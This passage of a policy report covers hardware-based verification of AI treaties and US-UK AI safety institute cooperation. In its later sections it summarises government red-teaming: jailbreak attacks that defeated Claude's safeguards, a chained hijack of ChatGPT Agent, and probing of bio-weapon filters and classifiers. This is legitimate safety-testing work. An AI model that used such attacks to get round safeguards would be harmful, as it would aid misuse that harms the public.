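Proving that a country has not trained a forbidden model is harder, because the receipts must then cover everything its chips did. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 FLOP per second can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If receipts for permitted work and idle time account for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of that capacity, only about 10^24 FLOP remains unexplained, too little for a 10^25 FLOP training run that month.

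A guarantee processor could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a training run from going above 10^26 FLOP without a licence, or by testing the model at intervals and halting training if its abilities passed an agreed level. But it can only act on what is visible in the computation, and searching a program for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

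Petrie and colleagues expect governments to begin with measures short of a treaty. AI companies already want to protect their weights from theft, and some chips can encrypt their memory and prove which software they are running. The United States could require stronger versions of these features in chips sold under export licences, to show that buyers had kept the chips in place and used them as declared. Years of ordinary use would expose faults in the design. If a serious incident later persuaded the major powers to limit AI development, they could extend the system to their own data centres. Each country would let foreign experts study the designs and take sample devices apart, and an international body would oversee production.

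The paper listed the AI Diffusion Rule as one source of pressure for such features because it set security conditions for some foreign data centres. That rule is no longer in force. The Chip Security Act might create some weaker pressure, although knowing where a chip is falls well short of knowing what it has been used for.

China would have good reason to distrust a device that began as an American export condition. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals could review an existing design together, create a new one jointly, or put two processors in each device, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. They guess that using two processors might raise the extra cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10%. They also propose that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices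 very thoroughly. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000), so the test would work only as one of several layers of protection.

### What exists, what needs work and what needs consent

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 hardware measures on four levels, from ready for use to speculative. The table shows his ratings for some of these measures. It also shows the political consent each would need between rivals, which he does not rate.

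| Measure | Ansari's technical rating | What a government would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Ready | Showing business records to a rival |
| Inspection of data centres | Ready | Foreign inspectors on site |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI | Access to its power data |
| Chip register, location checks by software | Near-term | Reporting every chip and transfer |
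| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research and development | Common firmware or hardware |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development | Rerunning secret work on a shared cluster |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research and development | Foreign power to stop its computers |
| Joint approval of large training runs | Speculative | A foreign veto |

Even the measures that are ready to use have weak points. Software trained to recognise AI workloads has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to mislead it. Checking a chip's location is cheaper. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

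Ansari's main finding is that the measures a treaty between many countries would rely on most are generally the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls on the chip, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If the work began now, it would finish between about 2032 and 2035. A few governments have the power to demand such controls because chipmaking is concentrated, but he expects that concentration to erode between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough. The maturity ratings are one author's reading of published work, so classified projects could be further ahead.

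Inspection is ready now and is the one treaty measure with a long record in arms control. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors with continuous access, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic could contribute to a sufficient regime at known sites. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the site switched off as a last resort, which is technically simple but would need the host country's permission. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods may make their hardware unnecessary if the main powers trust each other enough. The secure processor's main advantage is privacy, so governments could start with inspectors at the sites they consider least secret while the hardware matures.

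### Where treaty proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for checking or enforcing an international AI agreement. Koopmanschap helped write one of the eight, the regime by Al Ramiah and colleagues discussed earlier. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include rerunning declared workloads. For Al Ramiah's proposal and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, the comparison lists no method of finding hidden data centres.

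Four of the eight would ban training above a set limit. The other two in this group are a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Lead author | Training prohibited above | Lighter controls above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
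| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

The prohibited levels differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain why, but much of the difference seems to come from the designers' different aims. Miotti and Aguirre would let development continue under licence between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, which relies on a regulator to recognise a dangerous project and refuse it. Scher and Al Ramiah would ban everything in that range. Since tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP during 2026, these bans would outlaw new training runs of a size that companies already complete. They make sense as a way to halt progress at the frontier, but very little sense as a way to supervise it.

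The designers may also disagree about how much room to leave for better algorithms. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about 6.3 years, or in about 3.9 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. A low limit would therefore stay useful for longer without renegotiation, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless work in the meantime.

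A low limit is also harder to check, so the strictest treaty would depend on finding some very small data centres. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 10,000 can perform 10^25 in the same time. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months.

### Chips outside the system

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants that look too large for the building, whereas the equipment at a site with 1,000 could belong to a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cite image-recognition software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They conclude that detection weakens sharply under about 10,000 H100s, and that nobody can fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 if a government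 is actively hiding it. The difficulty of detecting smaller sites is the most serious objection to a low limit. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

The best way to limit hidden computing sites is to control the supply of chips. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through a few factories, so if inspectors tracked every new chip from there, hidden sites could not easily grow and their chips would gradually become obsolete. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement. Sales records would help, since the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of many others could be found too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Whistleblowers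 and spies would have to help find the rest, as they have with undeclared nuclear sites.

Millions of older chips lack the security features that Shavit and the flexHEG designers need. Aarne and Petrie propose an international census of these chips, followed by a recall to retrofit as many as possible. A few large companies own most of them and already keep records for export control. Inspectors could also monitor older chips from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The gateway is still a schematic design, and someone would have to check its records against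 the rules afterwards.

Developers may also stop needing large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and he warns that frontier training could stop being physically visible within a decade. Spreading a run over several registered data centres would not defeat Shavit's sampling, because inspectors choose from all registered chips, wherever they are. Aarne and Petrie add that anyone is unlikely ever to train a leading model on large numbers of home computers. But developers could still use a network of small unregistered sites, so distributed training makes a complete register even more important.

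### Who could switch the chips off

A chip that needs a licence to keep working gives power to whoever issues the licence. The United States designs most of these chips, so other countries could reasonably fear that it would use an off-switch in a trade dispute or a war. Beijing's reported suspicion of the H200 was a milder version of the same fear. Ansari treats the objection as political and doubts that better engineering can remove it. He points out that the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

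Petrie and colleagues offer two replies. Governments could use the hardware only for verification, which would let them see violations but give them no new means of stopping a chip. If they did want automatic enforcement, any change to the rules could require the signatures of several rival states. A dispute between those states could hold up the licences that chips need to keep running, so they suggest that a chip could then fall back to a basic set of permitted uses instead of shutting down. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail, and until somebody does, verification without an off-switch will be much easier for an importing country to accept.

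Even under joint control, a country that makes its own chips could go back to producing them without the guarantee processor. It would stay in the agreement only while it preferred that to a race. Using a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find the agreement stable if early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then defecting at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so the two choices are almost equal. A government that rated the danger lower or its own chances higher would leave. Its chances of winning would depend heavily on how long it could train in secret, and monthly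 sampling limits that time only for chips on the register.

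## What the US and UK institutes agreed and how each is set up

Britain and the United States have much less to hide from each other than the rivals those inspection schemes are meant for, and their cooperation on AI testing began with a far simpler document, a memorandum of understanding (MoU) between the two governments. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. An MoU sets out what the parties intend to do and normally creates no legal obligation.

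### The memorandum, item by item

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's key elements. The memorandum aims for an "interoperable programme of work", so that each institute can use what the other produces, and sets out five activities to achieve this.

The institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes. This matters because results depend heavily on how testers run a test, so two competent teams using different methods could disagree about the same model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of recording at least one success.

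The two institutes also intend to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. This is a modest but sensible start, because anyone can use such a model and neither institute would have to reveal a developer's unreleased work.

The third activity is technical research on frontier models, partly to help with "sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security". "Sociotechnical" refers to a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Of the five activities, this research comes closest to harmonising policy, but it is not a promise to adopt the same rules.

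The commitment on staff is weaker still, since the institutes intend only to "explore" personnel exchanges.

The last activity is sharing information about all of the institutes' work, subject to national laws and contracts. The contracts could be very restrictive. Both institutes get unreleased models through agreements with developers, which may give developers some control over what the two governments can tell each other. For example, if an agreement kept the results confidential, the British institute could send its American colleagues the test questions, but would need the developer's consent to send the model's scores.

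The governments also planned similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for testing. Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* adds that they would work together on evaluating both models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

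### What the memorandum leaves out

The summary describes only intentions, not legal obligations. It includes no budget or procedure for settling disputes, though there is little need for such a procedure because either side can end the partnership. The full memorandum may include more detail.

A more serious gap is that the memorandum gives neither institute a right of access to models. The two governments could hardly have granted one that way, because the models belong to companies. Each institute still has to reach its own agreements with developers, and if a developer refuses, neither government has broken a promise.

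The memorandum also stops short of mutual recognition of test results, although a shared method would make that easier to agree later.

The summary does not mention compute. It contains no training threshold, no duty to report large training runs, and nothing on chips or export controls. The "infrastructures" for evaluation might include computers that run tests, but these would be testing equipment rather than a target of regulation. The American side could have raised the subject, since Raimondo's department housed both the US institute and BIS, the agency that controls chip exports. The two governments chose to align how they test what a model can do, and left each country to decide which models to test and how to respond to a bad result.

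### Two bodies of unequal size

| | UK institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the 2026 reorganisation | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
| Basis | Government decision, announced in November 2023 | Government decision, announced in November 2023 |
| Mandate | Understand and test for risks from frontier AI | Test commercial AI for national-security risks, help industry with standards, assess foreign AI |
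| Staff | Its own, working with the national security community and other government experts | Its own, working with NIST staff and experts from other agencies |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, inferred from the US figure | About $10 million a year |
| Powers | No regulatory powers; tests by agreement | No regulatory powers; tests by agreement |

The US centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report of 30 November 2026 carried by WSOC-TV. These figures are rounded and unaudited, and the comparison leaves out help from elsewhere in government, which could be considerable on the American side. Even so, the US, home to most leading developers, seems to spend much less than Britain on its specialist testing body.

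When the US centre was renamed in June 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority. Its $10 million budget suggests that they have not. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

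In May 2026 the centre signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing of models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do. The agreements built on ones made before the Trump administration, which the two sides renegotiated to fit its priorities.

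Britain also deals with developers through statements of intent. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) describes the "shared intent" of the company and the science department to cooperate on AI security and other matters. As in the United States, the government has influence because the company wants to work with it.

It has become less clear which department runs the UK institute since Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026. A committee letter of 4 September, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It does not state which of them is now responsible for the institute. A move to the Cabinet Office would bring the institute closer to the prime minister, while a department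 responsible for trade would have more reason to weigh the institute's findings against relations with the US.

### From safety to security and "super intelligence"

Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institute's name, but the British change, in February 2025, seems to have affected the institute's work less than the American one did. In March 2026 Narayan described the British institute's purpose as deepening the government's understanding of frontier AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of ministers' written answers. He also stressed its work with the national security community and linked it to economic growth. Two years earlier, Donelan had put more weight on advancing the world's knowledge of AI safety, but testing advanced models was central to both descriptions.

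The British institute's concerns also extend beyond spies, weapons and hackers, despite the word "security" in its name. In November 2026 Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, though not with certainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He used this judgement to argue for international action on loss of control, a central concern of AI safety.

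The language changed more sharply when the US renamed its institute in June 2025. In 2024 Raimondo had said the partnership would address the "full spectrum of risks", including those to society more broadly. When her successor's department announced the new name, it complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre would help American innovation while checking that commercial systems met national-security standards.

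Much of the technical work continued, including evaluations, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers. But NIST now tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That wording fits poorly with dangers that evaluators suspect but cannot yet demonstrate, such as a future model escaping human control. The list is not exhaustive, however, and the centre has recently published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

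The centre also took on more openly competitive work, comparing American systems with those of adversaries and checking foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. In 2026 it assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The British institute could use such results, since it also wants to know what widely available Chinese models can do.

Standards are a likelier source of friction. In the 2024 memorandum, both governments planned to work with other countries on international standards for testing. NIST now wants the centre to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of such standards and to oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. If the British Parliament passed a strict frontier AI law, the centre might have to lobby against it while sharing test methods with the British institute.

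NIST's wider AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. Here again, the name doesn't fully reflect the work. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium's new task groups cover risks and impacts, bias in generative tools, chemical and biological security, and testing methods.

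The US centre's third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the order's title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* says it requires agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", on their websites and in new reports and policy documents. It does not require them to rewrite older regulations, contracts or grants. The order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term, so the term covers ordinary chatbots. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

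NIST's page gives the current name, CAISSI, but not the date of the change. The agency last modified its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the order, and news reports used the centre's new name in October. The centre therefore probably changed its name within weeks of the order.

This renaming does not appear to have changed the centre's main job. An earlier description, in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, matches the opening of the current one except that "AI" has become "SI". For the partnership, the new name mostly makes drafting awkward, since British officials still write about AI.

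### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Before that last change of name, the two governments had rewritten the aims of the partnership in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a much larger agreement covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. President Trump and Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the White House's text of the deal, gives the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work on measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff.

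The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership, though the refocusing is more evident. The deal states an intention to exchange staff, which the earlier agreement only planned to explore, but its clause on the institutes does not repeat the 2024 plans for a joint test or broad information sharing. The deal also creates no legal obligations and commits no money.

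Unlike the 2024 summary, the deal mentions compute, but as something to build, share and sell. The governments intend to give scientists access to computing power through national research facilities, so a British researcher might get time on an American supercomputer. They also intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The deal has no common threshold or reporting duty for large training runs, so a British regulator would learn nothing from it about an American developer's training run.

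The deal also depended on trade from the start, because it was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade agreement from May 2025. In December 2025 the United States suspended implementation of the technology deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Britain first had to make substantial progress in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American officials were unhappy about British rules on food and industrial goods, which have nothing to do with testing AI models. The two countries also disagreed over digital taxes and online safety rules.

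Work on the US-UK tech deal restarted cautiously in February 2026, mainly on nuclear power and fusion. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* relays the Financial Times account but notes that Reuters could not verify it. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, summarises the same Financial Times report and says the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not moving forward. RIA Novosti is a weak source for British-American relations, but this detail is consistent with the nuclear focus in CNA's account.

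Kirkwood (2026) reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial in late October. The dispute over Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies remained unresolved, and the United States was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduced such taxes. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments they had announced alongside the deal. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI part had resumed. Being included in a trade-linked deal brought the institutes publicity, but it also meant that an argument about food standards could delay political backing for their work.

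### A separate partnership on defence

The US and UK cooperate on defence AI through bodies other than the institutes. In September 2026, the two governments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems. It involves the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership's aims include protecting critical infrastructure and building systems that can work together at sea and in the air.

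The testing institutes are not among the named partners. Their knowledge could still be useful, because armed forces need to know how an AI system fails before they rely on it, and the US centre must already coordinate with the defence department. But military interoperability means two countries' systems can exchange information and operate together, which is a different problem from agreeing how to test a commercial model for dangerous abilities. The governments had not published a timetable, budget or list of projects when they announced the partnership.

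### Does the 2024 memorandum still stand?

The 2024 memorandum is probably still in force, although the evidence is indirect. The Technology Prosperity Deal expressly leaves the two governments' existing agreements unaffected, so neither signing nor suspending the deal ended the memorandum. On 19 March 2026, three months after the suspension, a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that the UK institute "has agreements in place" with its American counterpart. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not name the memorandum, and she could have meant a newer agreement that replaced it.

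The institutes also seem to have kept working together after the 2025 name changes and the suspension of the technology deal. NIST's news list, which appears to run from newest to oldest, has an item on a joint exercise by the two bodies above its May 2026 announcement of the renamed consortium. This continued work matters more than the memorandum's formal status, since the memorandum is a statement of intent that neither institute could enforce.

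## How the two institutes tested models together and what they found

Under the 2024 memorandum, the two institutes planned at least one joint test of a model that was already public. Within nine months they had tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute had signed agreements with both companies that year, and NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

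### Two models tested before release

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, had "a limited period of access" to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, but their report does not give the number of days (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They told Anthropic their first findings before the release and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the public could start using the model.

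The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this joint testing, while MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls it parallel, which seems more accurate because each institute ran its own tests. The institutes then helped each other improve the methods and interpret the results. The British institute chose not to publish its biology results, so only the American ones are public.

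The institutes tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, under a similar arrangement, but did not report on safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety report, mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

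The table shows each model's score, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets. The comparison models were an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, with the upgraded Claude added in December. Not every test included all of them.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" tasks | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
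| Hacking, "apprentice" tasks | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Hacking, 40 competition tasks | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving machine-learning programs | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Machine-learning engineering | UK | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The report on o1 gives two figures for its apprentice-level score, 46% in the summary and 36% in the main text.

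The US centre tested the models' biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from the public benchmark LAB-Bench. With software tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables, but did much worse on scientific figures, laboratory protocols and the planning of cloning experiments. The o1 model matched the experts only on tables.

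These scores are now out of date. By spring 2026 every leading model could solve all the basic tasks in a newer British hacking suite, and the best solved about 70% of its expert tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers have released stronger models since then. The 2024 reports are still useful because they describe the methods in unusual detail, including the mistakes.

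### From a set of tasks to a score

In most of the hacking tests, the model has to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden on a simulated computer, which a program can check. The US centre used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. The British institute used 15 public tasks and 32 private ones. Other researchers can repeat a public test, but a model may have seen the solutions during training. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks, which is consistent with this, but the institute had too few tasks to be sure.

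The testers then connect the model to tools. Their software sends the model the task. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it in an isolated environment and sends back the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages on Cybench.

A model that handles tools badly can get a low score that has little to do with its other abilities. In one British test, models had to answer questions using tools that might be faulty. The o1 model succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. Faults in how the early version of o1 handled tools probably explain at least part of this gap.

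Testers also improve the prompts and tools on practice tasks before the real test. In November, the testers tuned these mainly for the two Claude models, which may have made the OpenAI models look worse. They accepted this because they mostly wanted to avoid underestimating the new model.

The scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. In the hacking tests, a model got ten attempts at each task, and the main score was the share of tasks it solved at least once. Claude succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts on Cybench and solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard, ten independent attempts would have solved about 95% of them (1 − 0.735^10). The actual share was much lower because the model solved the easy tasks almost every time and never solved most of the others.

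Extra attempts helped much more in the American machine-learning test, where a model had to improve an existing program. The o1 model averaged 48% per attempt, about the same as the upgraded Claude's 49%. When only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, o1 averaged 81% and Claude 73%. So o1 was the better choice for a user who could make ten attempts and recognise the best one.

For that test, the US centre scored each result on a scale from the original program to the best human solution:

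$$s = \frac{x - b}{h - b}$$

Here x is the model's result, b is the result of the original program and h is the best human result. If the original program classifies 60% of images correctly and the best human solution 90%, a model that reaches 75% scores 50%. If the original program classified only 45% correctly, the same result would score 67%. The scores therefore depend partly on the quality of the original program.

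A question's format can also change a score. For the o1 report, the US centre rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice sequence questions so that models had to produce their own answers. Most models did worse, which suggests that the original format had let them eliminate wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379, and the marking gave no credit for being close.

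Finally, interpreting the score requires a human comparison. The experts who took LAB-Bench could skip questions but the models could not, so the US centre gave the experts the credit they would have earned on average by guessing on the questions they skipped. An expert who answered 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and skipped the other 20 would get 85%. For Cybench, the comparison was the time the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition. No model in either report solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes.

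Staff at the UK institute also intervened manually when a model failed. On one difficult hacking task, Claude repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses it needed but could not exploit the third, even with hints. Its automatic score was zero, the same as for a model that found nothing.

### Can the two governments' figures be compared?

The two institutes' results differ most on machine learning, where Claude scored 57% in the US test and 5% in the UK test. The US test gave partial credit for any improvement to a program. The UK test used longer tasks and counted an attempt as a success only if it scored above 80%. If that cut-off had been applied to Claude's average score on each US task, Claude would have passed one of the nine, or 11%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the scoring, and the difference in tasks could easily explain the rest.

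Both institutes' hacking tests suggest that the upgraded Claude was about as capable at hacking as models already on sale. In the American test, it solved 13 of 40 tasks, one fewer than the best comparison model. In the British test, it solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks, one more than the best comparison model. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their success rates means little.

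The two institutes' results agreed less about o1. In the American test, o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. In the British test, it performed as well as the upgraded Claude or slightly worse. A different mix of tasks could explain this. The American result alone might have led someone to call o1 the best of the current models at hacking, a conclusion the British result would not support.

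Even figures from the same body are hard to compare over time. The US centre tested the upgraded Claude on machine learning in both reports, and its score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December. The centre had doubled the number of attempts and raised the limit from 60 messages to 100, which should have raised the score, if anything. The December average covers only eight tasks, although the text refers to nine. Leaving out the missing task would have raised the November score to 58%, so its absence does not explain the fall. The older Claude dropped much further, from 46% to 30%, while GPT-4o barely changed.

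If one institute's results for the same model can differ by eight points when it tests again a month or two later, an eight-point gap between two institutes is weak evidence of a real difference. The published error bars mainly reflect the choice of tasks and do not include the effect of changing the tools, prompts or limits, so they cannot show whether such a gap is real.

Both bodies tested Claude's safeguards with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and shared an attack that the British institute had developed against the older Claude. But the British institute recorded whether the model complied, while the US centre rated how helpful each answer was from 1 to 5. Suppose 100 answers consist of 50 detailed ones, 30 vague ones and 20 refusals. The British method would report 80% compliance. If the detailed answers scored 4, the vague ones 2 and the refusals 1, the US average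 would be 2.8 out of 5. Nobody could calculate one figure from the other without the original answers.

Both methods used another AI model to mark the answers. The US centre adjusted its marker until it agreed reasonably well with staff on 50 hand-graded answers. The marker gave the same score as staff on 32 of them and was within one point on 47. It was probably less accurate on new answers, because the centre had adjusted it using these 50. British staff checked at least 80 randomly chosen answers for most combinations of model, attack and question set, and agreed with their marker more than 90% of the time.

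Despite these differences, both bodies found that known attacks defeated Claude's safeguards. Using the shared attack, the British institute got a compliant answer on 78% of single attempts, and for 98% of the requests it got at least one compliant answer in five attempts. At least half the answers scored 4 or 5 for each of the four attacks the US centre tried, so a British attack also worked for the American team. This is the closest the two reports come to independent replication, and it is more convincing than either team's figures alone.

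Mutual recognition would also require both institutes to use the same tasks, limits and marking. Otherwise, if a law required extra precautions above a certain hacking score, a British score could not be used in place of an American one. The institutes could agree on a small common set of tests and each run its own private tests alongside it.

### Repairing safeguards in 2025

During 2025 the institutes' published work moved from scoring new models to finding faults in safeguards for the companies to repair. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September. Both had an obvious interest in presenting it as a success, but they admitted to some serious faults.

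The US centre examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the centre understand the design, and it later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two faults that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the faults were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

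The British institute instead worked on the safeguards that stop OpenAI's systems from helping people make biological weapons. The work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement of policies and the training of its filters. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the faults the institute reported.

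OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts during the tests. This made testing faster, but with the system on, real attackers would have found some of the same faults much harder to discover. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a general way around them took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings.

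Both governments tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They tested several versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found faults before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company repaired some faults directly but redesigned the safeguards in response to another, because a narrow repair would have left similar weaknesses open. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took or which government found which fault.

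It is hard to tell how closely the two governments worked together on these tests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the American evaluations were "completed in partnership with" the British institute. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also praises the collaboration, but neither document says which institute did what. OpenAI's account seems to describe two separate projects. Anthropic's could describe either close teamwork or two teams that attacked the same filters and shared their findings.

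The 2025 work probably did more immediate good than the 2024 reports, because the companies fixed the problems the testers found. The 2024 reports listed the tests and scores, but the 2025 accounts contain hardly any measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how often attacks succeeded before and after the fixes.

### Less joint publication, more separate work

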